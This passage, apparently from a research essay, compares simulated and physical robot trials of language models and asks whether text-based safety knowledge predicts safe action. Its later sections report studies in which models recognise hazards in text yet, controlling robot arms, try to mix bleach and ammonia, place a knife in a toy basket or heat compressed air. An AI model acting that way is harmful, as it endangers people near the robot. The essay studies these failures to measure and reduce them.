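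Simulation can leave out the time a language model spends computing, which is perhaps the most important omission for such a model. RoboDojo's standard budgets allow at most 76 seconds of movement, but Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per attempt while the simulation was paused.

Simulated results can still help predict real ones. NVIDIA reports that robot policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, as on RoboArena, which uses physical robots. But the ranking can stay the same even if every policy does worse on physical robots. Three policies that succeed in 60%, 40% and 20% of simulated attempts would keep their ranking if they succeeded in 30%, 20% and 10% of real ones. When a simulation pauses for each decision, a language model also benefits far more than a policy that decides in a fraction of a second, so its simulated rank may be too high. The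 evidence that simulated results predict real ones comes from short tasks at a table, not long household chores.

### Eight robots without demonstrations

In the physical trials, Astra received no demonstrations, but it usually received written information about the robot, such as its joint limits, and sometimes advice on where to grip. Most trials lasted at most about an hour. An operator held an emergency stop, and people judged success by the physical result, not by Astra's own report.

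| Robot | Results |
|---|---|
| Franka 3 arm | Stacking blocks 6 of 6; folding cloth 2 of 4; inserting a plug 0 of 3 |
| Franka Panda arm | Stacking tape rolls 3 of 3; folding a towel 2 of 2; folding cloth 1 of 2; inserting a plug 0 of 5 |
| PiPER arm | Nesting containers 3 of 3; folding clothes 3 of 3; inserting a plug 0 of 3 |
| Two Piper arms | Twelve tasks, 14 of 14 (demonstration runs) |
| Two arms with robot hands | Grasping a toy 3 of 3 and a bottle 1 of 3 with scripts that people wrote; grasping a toy 0 of 3 with Astra's own code |
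| Galaxea R1 Pro, wheeled with two arms | Pressing a washing machine's button 2 of 2; six table tasks 9 of 9 (reported runs only); collecting flowers 0 of 2 |
| AgileX Tracer, wheeled with one arm | Finding and approaching things 9 of 23 |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Walking up to a table 3 of 3; picking up and dropping a toy 2 of 3 |

The researchers count 17 successes in 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects. That total matches stacking and nesting with the three single arms (12 of 12) plus picking up toys with robot hands (5 of 6). The 12 of 12 is cleaner evidence, because at least one of the toys was plush and three of the toy attempts used the scripts that people had written. It shows that Astra could do ordinary picking and placing with real objects, though a true success rate as low as 78% would still produce 12 successes in a row about one time in twenty. The 14 of 14 and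 9 of 9 are weaker evidence of reliability, because they cover only the runs that the researchers presented.

All 11 attempts to insert a plug failed. On the Panda, Astra gripped the plug without checking whether that grip would let it push the pins into the socket. In one attempt, after 117 tool calls, it found that each small push moved the plug less than the one before, then backed off by 2.2 mm and reported that it could not confirm the insertion. On the PiPER, the pins and the socket were barely visible in the camera images, and the arm could not easily reach a position with a better view. So Astra had trouble with seeing and planning as well as with pushing accurately.

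With the PiPER arm, Astra kept trying to take a cup by its handle, even when the arm could reach the handle only awkwardly or not at all, unless the prompt named other places to grip. The handle is generally the right place to hold a cup, but it was the wrong choice for that cup and that arm. In the container-nesting trials, the prompt did suggest gripping a cup by its wall or rim, so people had supplied part of the judgement behind those three successes.

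### Comparing the same kinds of task

Astra got its best simulated scores with demonstrations and up to ten times the usual step limit, neither of which it had in the physical trials. RoboDojo allows a fairer comparison because it includes tasks similar to three of the physical ones, and Astra had already attempted them in September without demonstrations.

| Task | Simulated, no demonstrations, standard budget | Simulated, demonstrations, up to tenfold budget | Physical, no demonstrations |
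|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 44 of 50 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Folding clothes, cloth or towels | 36 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 11 |
| Plugging in a charger or plug | 0 of 50 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 11 |

Without demonstrations, Astra did about as well with physical objects as with simulated ones in all three rows of the table. The only large gap is for plug insertion, between the physical robot's score and the best simulated score, in the middle column. Much of that gap may come from the physical robot's lack of demonstrations and retries, so the table gives little reason to think that the simulator's physics made the task too easy.

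The simulated and physical tests match only roughly. The simulated robot had two arms and the physical ones had one, the plugs were different, and the physical trials limited time instead of the number of steps. The standard for success in physical folding was also lenient. On the PiPER, a smaller, layered packet of cloth counted as folded even if it had wrinkles and uneven edges, and one successful fold on the Panda took 196 minutes.

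Demonstrations can help with real objects too. In the GPT-GEAR trials on a physical robot, a single demonstration raised Astra's success rate from 40% to 80%. An obvious next test is to give Astra recordings of successful plug insertions on one of these arms. If it still failed, the difference between simulated and real contact would become a much more likely explanation.

Comparing overall scores can also make reality look easier than simulation. Astra succeeded in 57.1% of its simulated attempts in RoboLab, which were mostly at picking and placing, and in all 12 of its physical attempts at stacking and nesting. The difference presumably comes from the tasks, since RoboLab has 120 with varied objects and instructions, while the physical trials had three simple ones.

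### Retries on a physical robot

A simulated gripper that bumps into a socket can back off and try again, but the same bump often ends a physical trial. On the Franka 3, the first failed insertion typically hit the socket and triggered a protective stop. The robot also stopped when its gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth. Two of the three insertion attempts on the PiPER ended in a collision fault, and Astra could not recover from such faults.

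Extra attempts help much less when a failure can stop the robot for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 and stops the robot for good with probability 0.4, the overall chance of success is only one in three, even with unlimited time.

Long trials also strain the hardware. The Galaxea tried twice to collect four flowers in a basket, but its torso overheated both times, ending one attempt with no flowers in the basket and the other with one. During repeated grasps, a robot hand's finger joints stalled under load, and the hand reached 62 °C, the limit Astra had set for itself.

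The humanoid's two successful attempts to pick up a toy and drop it took about 75 and 88 minutes. Astra spent about 90% of that time computing. With instant answers, the same movements would still have taken roughly 7 or 8 minutes in the shorter attempt, which is very slow for picking up a toy.

Delay can change what a robot can do with an object. Astra twice drove the Galaxea to a washing machine and pressed its Warm button, taking 41 to 52 minutes. The researchers counted both attempts as successes, but the machine did not start. They think it needed someone to press Start soon after Warm, although it also showed a fault code in one attempt. If they are right, the robot's speed matters as much as the size of its fingers, because a person can use the machine but a robot that takes too long between the two buttons can't.

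### A simulated home that keeps running

A simulator can keep running while a model computes. The same researchers did this in their prototype household test, set in the simulated apartment where Astra let a sink overflow. While Astra computed, the robot continued its previous command and the rest of the apartment kept changing. The instructions stated a need, such as making breakfast before the resident leaves, and Astra had to work out the steps.

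In one episode, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, then began carrying fruit to the table, leaving the door open for nearly eight minutes. Astra had surely learned from text that people close refrigerators, but no instruction mentioned the door, and the open door did not block the next step. A test that checked only the final state would have missed the mistake, because the door was closed by the end.

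In another episode, Astra watched an egg through the robot's head camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds. By the time the robot had turned off the burner, about 90 seconds after the egg had set, the egg was charred.

Those 8 seconds account for less than a tenth of the delay, so a faster decision at that point would not have saved the egg, but Astra could have saved it by allowing for the delay. A cook who needs 90 seconds to reach the burner should start 90 seconds before the egg is done, or earlier if the pan will stay hot. To choose a workable action in a kitchen, a model therefore has to predict when the action will take effect as well as what it will do.

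Like the overflowing sink, these episodes are illustrations from a simulator. They are good evidence that pausing the simulator's clock hides some mistakes, but not that Astra would make the same mistakes in a real kitchen. The researchers also warn that a badly simulated joint or contact can make a model wrongly appear to succeed or fail.

They propose scoring such tasks by how useful the result is to the resident and when it arrives. In their example, toast is worth 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1. Breakfast keeps its full value for 15 minutes, then loses it steadily, reaching zero at 30. If the two figures are multiplied, toast after 12 minutes scores 0.5, while the complete breakfast after 24 minutes scores 1 × (30 − 24)/15 = 0.4, so a robot this slow should make only toast. Many existing tests can't reward that choice. In BEHAVIOR's bacon task, for instance, burnt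 bacon still counts as cooked, and the stove can be left on.

Another new benchmark, Robots' Last Exam, starts from work that people want done. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the benchmark opened to the public on 28 November with ten scenes based on real jobs, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier.

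### Ember-0 and the next version of Astra

Three or four attempts per task can show that something is possible, but they are too few to measure progress. Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, is much better suited to measuring it. Each model attempts 16 tasks 30 times each on a physical robot with two arms. XDOF runs six workstations in parallel to complete a model's 480 attempts in a day, and people label the failed grasps and collisions.

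The Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% two months later, in November. With 480 attempts each, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise of 21.6 points.

The largest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, where success rose from 10% to 90%. Averaged over the 16 tasks, that adds 5 points to the overall rise. The other 15 tasks improved by about 18 points on average. GPT-6 Astra surely knew what tongs are for, so its successor probably improved by seeing, planning or moving better rather than by learning a new fact about tongs.

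Handling of soft objects also improved. No model had unfolded a T-shirt in 143 earlier valid attempts on Ember-0. GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded one and also tied a knot in a rope, although the robot had no sense of touch and could not adjust its grip while waiting for the model's next decision. The average wait had fallen only from 15 seconds to 10.1.

Two of the tasks depend on noticing a less obvious use of an object. In one, the robot must pull a towel to bring a soft toy within reach, and in the other it must tilt a tray to roll a ball into a bowl. 量子位 reports progress on both but gives no separate figures. In XDOF's earlier results, models usually understood the task and proposed a reasonable plan, then failed while gripping, making contact or carrying out several movements in a row, which suggests that choosing a plan was not the main difficulty.

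Ember-0 compares two models on the same physical tasks, so it measures progress well, but it can't measure how much success a model loses outside a simulator. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in AA-Robotics-Sim, a simulated humanoid test, but the gap between that result and the 41.2% doesn't measure the loss either, because the robot and tasks were different and the model had five practice episodes per task in the simulation. With cloth, GPT-6.2 Astra did better outside the simulator. It could unfold a real T-shirt, while no model got any simulated laundry into the washing machine.

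Artificial Analysis, which runs the humanoid test, also previewed a physical test in October, AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models controlled a robot arm in its laboratory. Comparing scores from the two tests would not isolate the effect of simulation either, because a single arm doesn't have to walk or coordinate two hands. The most direct way to isolate it would be to copy Ember-0's 16 tasks into a simulator, with the same arms and cameras, and run the same model first with the clock paused and then with it running. The difference between those two scores would measure the effect of delay. Any remaining difference between the score with the clock running and the physical score would come mainly from friction, soft materials, sensors and motors.

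### How fast the figures are changing

The physical results from October are for a model that OpenAI had already followed with a newer one by late November. Playground, which ranks and evaluates robot-control models, combines results from many benchmarks into an index based on the odds that one model beats another. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the top score on this index rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months.

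A ninefold rise in odds can mean only a small rise in win rate. By November, the leader's odds of beating Physical Intelligence's π0 were about 104 to 1, a win rate of about 99%. If the odds had been nine times lower in August, the leader would already have won about 92% of comparisons. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, it rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months.

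Performance on precision tasks changed most abruptly. Playground found no measurable progress on them between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months the leader's odds rose 21-fold. Most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

If the pace since September continues, Playground expects that within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading physical benchmark, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. That forecast extends a trend of less than three months, driven largely by GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it could easily be far off. All 11 plug insertions failed, but that is unlikely to be a lasting limit. GPT-6.2 Astra might already do better on the same three arms.

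## What text-only evaluations can establish about physical competence

Physical trials are slow and sometimes damage the robot, so developers will keep testing models in writing first. In a text-only evaluation, the model answers written questions without handling anything. A high score is good evidence that the model holds general judgements about objects, such as that a glass will probably break if someone drops it. It also suggests that the model can rank listed options and warn of a hazard described in the question. But it doesn't establish that the model will notice the hazard in a cluttered kitchen, choose a movement that works for a particular robot arm, or stop the arm in time.

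### From a text score to a success rate

Suppose a robot has to pick up many different mugs. The model knows the right place to hold a mug 95% of the time, which is roughly what a text test would measure. It reads the scene correctly 80% of the time, and it executes the movement properly 30% of the time. The chance that all three go right is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.30 ≈ 0.23.

With a perfect text score, the model would succeed 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of the time, about one more mug per hundred. Raising execution from 30% to 60% would double the success rate to about 46%.

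Multiplying the figures assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, so that the model is no more likely to misread or drop a mug it has misjudged than any other mug. Real errors probably cluster, because an oddly shaped mug is harder to judge, see and hold. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the model would succeed 30% of the time, and a perfect text score would add nothing. If they overlapped as little as possible, it would succeed 5% of the time (100 − 5 − 20 − 70), and a perfect text score would raise this to 10%. Correcting the 5% of wrong judgements can't add more than 5 percentage points, however the errors overlap.

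The same limit explains why near-perfect scores can't predict differences in physical performance. All nine models in RoboCurve's bowl test would have received the same mark on a question about the right grip, although some were far better than others at the task itself. Small differences between high scores may also be due to chance. A model that is right 95% of the time in the long run will usually score between 92% and 98% on a test of 200 questions.

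A harder test would spread the scores out again, but that would help only if the harder questions tested whatever limits how well the models handle objects. Trick questions about rare kitchen tools probably don't test that.

### When a low score misleads

A low score also doesn't show that a model could do little with a robot. If a trained controller took over the movements in the example and executed 90% of them properly, the success rate would rise from 23% to 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 68% without any change to the model. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly did better when it called on trained policies than when it controlled an arm directly for similar kitchen tasks.

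Underestimating a model can be dangerous too. Berman and colleagues point out that someone could plausibly already connect a language model to a bench-mounted robot arm for laboratory automation or light manufacturing, so even modest gains in handling matter for safety. A developer who tests a model only with written questions, or only with raw motor commands, may underrate what it could do when a customer pairs it with a good controller.

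### Trott's argument about tests made of language

In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes a problem that better questions wouldn't solve. To test a model that handles only text, a researcher has to put both the task and the correct response into words. But if both can be put into words, a model could in principle have learned to connect them from words alone. Anything that can't be described is therefore left out of the test. Trott concludes that it is very hard to find the limits of training on language when language is also the only means of testing.

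Trott borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to every possible input. Nobody reading its answers could distinguish it from a machine that understands. Trott still recommends testing models with altered versions of a task, which can expose many shortcuts, but he doesn't think this removes the difficulty in principle.

Trott calls it absurd to test a model that only reads and writes on picking up a cup of coffee, comparing this to asking people how high they can levitate. That seems right, but many current models also take images and can send commands to a robot arm, so the test is reasonable for them. The command is still a string of numbers, but researchers don't have to write down the correct one in advance, because they can watch whether the cup leaves the table. The test can therefore cover things that people do well but describe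 badly, such as judging how hard to squeeze a paper cup.

Block's machine, which relies on stored responses, is also much less plausible for handling objects than for answering written questions. A written question about where to hold a mug has only a few sensible answers. To handle a mug on a half-metre square of table, if its position matters to 5 mm and its direction to 10°, the machine needs 100 × 100 × 36 = 360,000 stored responses. With a second object on the table, it needs about 130 billion.

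A robot test still can't settle what language can teach. If the model lifts the cup, Trott's own reasoning implies that it could have learned to produce the right numbers from text. If it fails, it may have had a poor view of the cup or lacked a measurement, as GPT-6 Astra did in the GPT-GEAR trials until the researchers supplied the contact forces as written numbers. Text could convey much of what Astra needed to know about the contact, but Astra hadn't been given that information before then.

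### Written, pictured and filmed hazards

Misinterpreting a score matters most when someone could get hurt. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Google DeepMind technical report, distinguishes two kinds of robot safety. Roboticists have traditionally worked on physical action safety, which includes avoiding collisions and limiting forces. Semantic action safety means respecting the constraints of ordinary, unstructured places, for example by not handing a hot drink to a small child.

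Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests the second kind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, released that September. The researchers used a language model to turn injury reports from American hospitals into 319 written scenarios, and had people label the answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action would change the risk. Other parts of the benchmark use generated videos, and images paired with a statement of a robot's physical limits.

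| What the model had to do | Result for leading models of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct at best |
| Judge the severity of any injury after the action | 66% correct at best |
| Recognise the risk in a video | 27 points below the text score for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 points below for GPT-5 |
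| Point to objects while respecting a robot's stated limits | Broke the limits in at least 38.6% of cases |

Models scored lower on questions about actions, particular scenes or particular bodies. Among questions about the limits of a robot's body, the best models had the most trouble with the shape and type of its gripper. In one question, the models were told that the gripper was a simple clamp, which can't lift an object that would rotate because its weight hangs to one side. Asked for a safe place to grip, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places. A robot holding a mug by the rim faces the same problem.

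Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of people's on average, but picking out a moment in a recording doesn't require a fast answer. The videos last 5 to 10 seconds, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 10 seconds per decision on XDOF's physical robot. A robot relying on that model would often still be waiting for an answer when the video ended.

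Google DeepMind has since built a faster model for directing robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that it locates key moments in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a robot pours coffee at 50 ml a second, an error of that size means about 48 ml too much or too little. They also report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear.

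The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model while it directs a robot's controller. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls to the controller, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is unsure. This is much closer to acting than answering a multiple-choice question is.

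Google DeepMind doesn't treat good benchmark scores as a guarantee of safety. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports significant gains on safety benchmarks but tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work. Its page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping when a person enters the work area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

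### Whether models that name a hazard also avoid it

Early simulator tests suggested that language models could be careless when directing a robot. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang et al., 2024) tested nine systems built on GPT-4 on 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The most cautious system refused 10% of the hazardous instructions that spelled out what to do, and six of the nine refused none. These figures are old, and *SafeMind* (2025) reports that one of the systems that had refused none refused 37% when it ran on GPT-4o. A refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and went ahead.

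To separate these, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, tested the same models on the same simulated kitchens in two ways. In the first, the model looked for hazards in a scene, such as a phone in a sink. In the second, it had to deal with any hazard before continuing a household task, for example by removing the phone before washing a knife. The table gives results when the models had both an image and a written description of the scene.

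| Model | Named the hazard | Chose the step that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 ER | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |

No robot moved in either part. In the second part, the model only had to name the next step, and the researchers supplied a correct history of the steps so far. Poor motor control therefore can't explain the gap, and poor vision is an unlikely explanation because the models were given written descriptions. A general inability to plan doesn't explain it either, since Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected step 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models prioritise finishing the task over removing the hazard, and that answers to questions are a "poor proxy" for safe behaviour.

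The scores for naming hazards somewhat overstate the models' ability, because nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had put none. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 ER's written answers badly understated its behaviour. From images alone, it named only 5.6% of the hazards that could spoil food but chose the right step for 93.5% of them. If that step was something as ordinary as closing a fridge, the model may have chosen it because the step is routine.

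Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) first asked nine models whether single actions were safe, such as switching on a microwave with a metal spoon inside. The models then planned whole household tasks in scenes with an average of 12 potential hazards. Everything was in text, and the scene descriptions were accurate.

If a model spots each hazard with probability *r* and the misses are independent, it spots all 12 with probability *r*¹². The third column of the table gives this estimate, and the last two columns give the share of plans in which a checking program found no hazard. For the last column, the models had examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise.

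| Model | Unsafe single actions spotted | Estimated hazard-free plans | Actual, without safety advice | Actual, with all the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 91% | 37.5% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 73% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 64% | 31.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 36% | 28.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 5% | 24.7% | 60.5% |

The estimate is rough, because a plan can avoid a dirty plate by luck and not every hazard comes up in every plan, and it is far too low for GPT-4.1. Still, it shows that a model can judge more than nine in ten single actions correctly and produce mostly unsafe plans without being especially weak at planning. Small errors of judgement can't explain the first three models' low figures when they were given no safety advice, but with all the help their figures come close to the estimate or exceed it. The questions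 about single actions included a safety reminder, so much of the gap may come from whether the models were reminded about safety.

*IS-Bench* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulated household tasks. A reminder to reason about safety raised the share of precautions that Gemini 2.5 Pro took from 30.3% to 62.9%, though reminders also made models complete fewer tasks. It concludes that models mostly fail to recognise risks for themselves, rather than being unable to follow safety rules they are given.

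A plan has to work as well as be safe, and Gemini 3 Pro's plans were both safe and successful for at most 78.2% of tasks. Qwen3-32B judged single actions most accurately overall when harmless ones were included, but its plans were both safe and successful for at most 31.3% of tasks.

### The same instructions in chat and on a robot

Similar gaps appear when models control physical arms. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five unsafe instructions and varied the form of the response. The models refused 73% of the time when asked for step-by-step instructions in text, 25% when writing programs for a simulated robot, and 19% when giving it gripper positions. Adding a list naming the objects barely changed the last rate, which became 18%. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper positions. GPT-5.6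 Sol refused every text request but none of its physical trials.

The transcripts suggest several causes. Some models never recognised the dangerous object, while others named it but didn't work out what would follow. In 21 of 22 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed, but in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour both into one cup. In the 174 trials where models went along with the task of putting a can of compressed air on a burner, none mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models raise these dangers when asked in text.

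Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, paired the two kinds of test more closely. GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap robot arm and received instructions such as to put a knife in a toy basket. It refused in none of the 15 trials, attempted the harmful action in every one and completed it in four. Grover then showed the model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and agreed to all 15 harmless ones used for comparison.

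So Astra could recognise these dangers but didn't apply that knowledge while controlling the arm. Only 3 of its 464 responses as controller mentioned possible harm. This may be partly because the robot's software prompted it only for the next movement towards the goal, and let it opt out only of goals that "cannot be achieved". Grover did not vary the software's wording, so this is a guess. The other 11 attempts failed because the arm fumbled, which is not evidence of safety, since a model with better control would probably have completed more of them.

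If the trouble is that nobody asks the model, it may be easy to fix. Grover proposes asking it before the first movement, though he tested this only on recorded images. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of programs that control physical systems, describes a stricter arrangement called LEASH, in which a separate model reviews the task, each proposed action, and each pour or gripper release. On 92 simulated tasks, LEASH cut the rate at which GPT-6 Astra caused harm from 11.23% to zero, and that of the smaller GPT-6 Luna from 61.23% to 12.68%. These results are for the model and the reviewer together, so they don't show that Astra would be safe in a robot without the reviewer.

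Refusing isn't always the best response. Someone who asks a robot to clear a table with a knife on it, for example, probably wants the table cleared. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for six responses, including asking for clarification, going ahead within limits, recovering from a problem and calling a person.

### A test that would measure transfer

Researchers would measure how far judgements carry over by having a model judge a set of objects in words and then handle those same objects. They could follow the design of *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), which tests what an agent knows about a briefly described risk, then whether it recognises the risk in a record of actual events, and then what it does when placed in the same situation.

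A test of handling would first ask the model a general question, such as where one can hold a jar. It would then give the model the gripper's dimensions and the camera images from the start of the trial, and ask where this gripper should hold this jar. Finally, the model would try to lift the jar. The questions and the attempt should take place in separate sessions, because answering a question first might change what the model does.

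A test of whether a model's judgments about objects predict how well it handles them should use objects that models misjudge about half the time. Suppose a model successfully handles 60% of the objects it judged correctly and 40% of those it misjudged. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 95 objects of each kind, or 190 in all. If the model judged 95% of the objects correctly, they would need about 1,000 in all, because so few would be misjudged. The 190 should be different objects or arrangements, since lifting the same mug 190 times would reveal little about mugs in general.

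Each model should work with several bodies, for example a narrow gripper, a wide one and a suction cup, so that the right answer for the same object depends on the body. Ten models, three bodies and 190 objects make 5,700 attempts. At XDOF's pace of 480 a day, those would take about 12 days, which seems reasonable for a question this important.

Results should be reported separately for four outcomes: right answer and success, right answer and failure, wrong answer and success, and wrong answer and failure. SafetyALFRED also reports a single figure for how often a model's answers and actions agree, which is misleading because a model that neither names nor removes a hazard counts as consistent. Gemma 3 4B named 29.8% of the hazards and removed 1.5%, but its agreement score was 71.0%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65.2%.

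Researchers should also record what else the robot does while completing a task, so that a robot that lifts the jar but knocks a glass off the table doesn't get full marks. Li and colleagues' review cites SafeVLA-Bench, in which robot policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were still unsafe in 18–28% of episodes.

Researchers could test whether right answers also cause success by repeating the attempts and telling the model the right grip in a randomly chosen half. If this made no difference even on the objects the model had misjudged, teaching it better answers about jars would probably not help it lift them.
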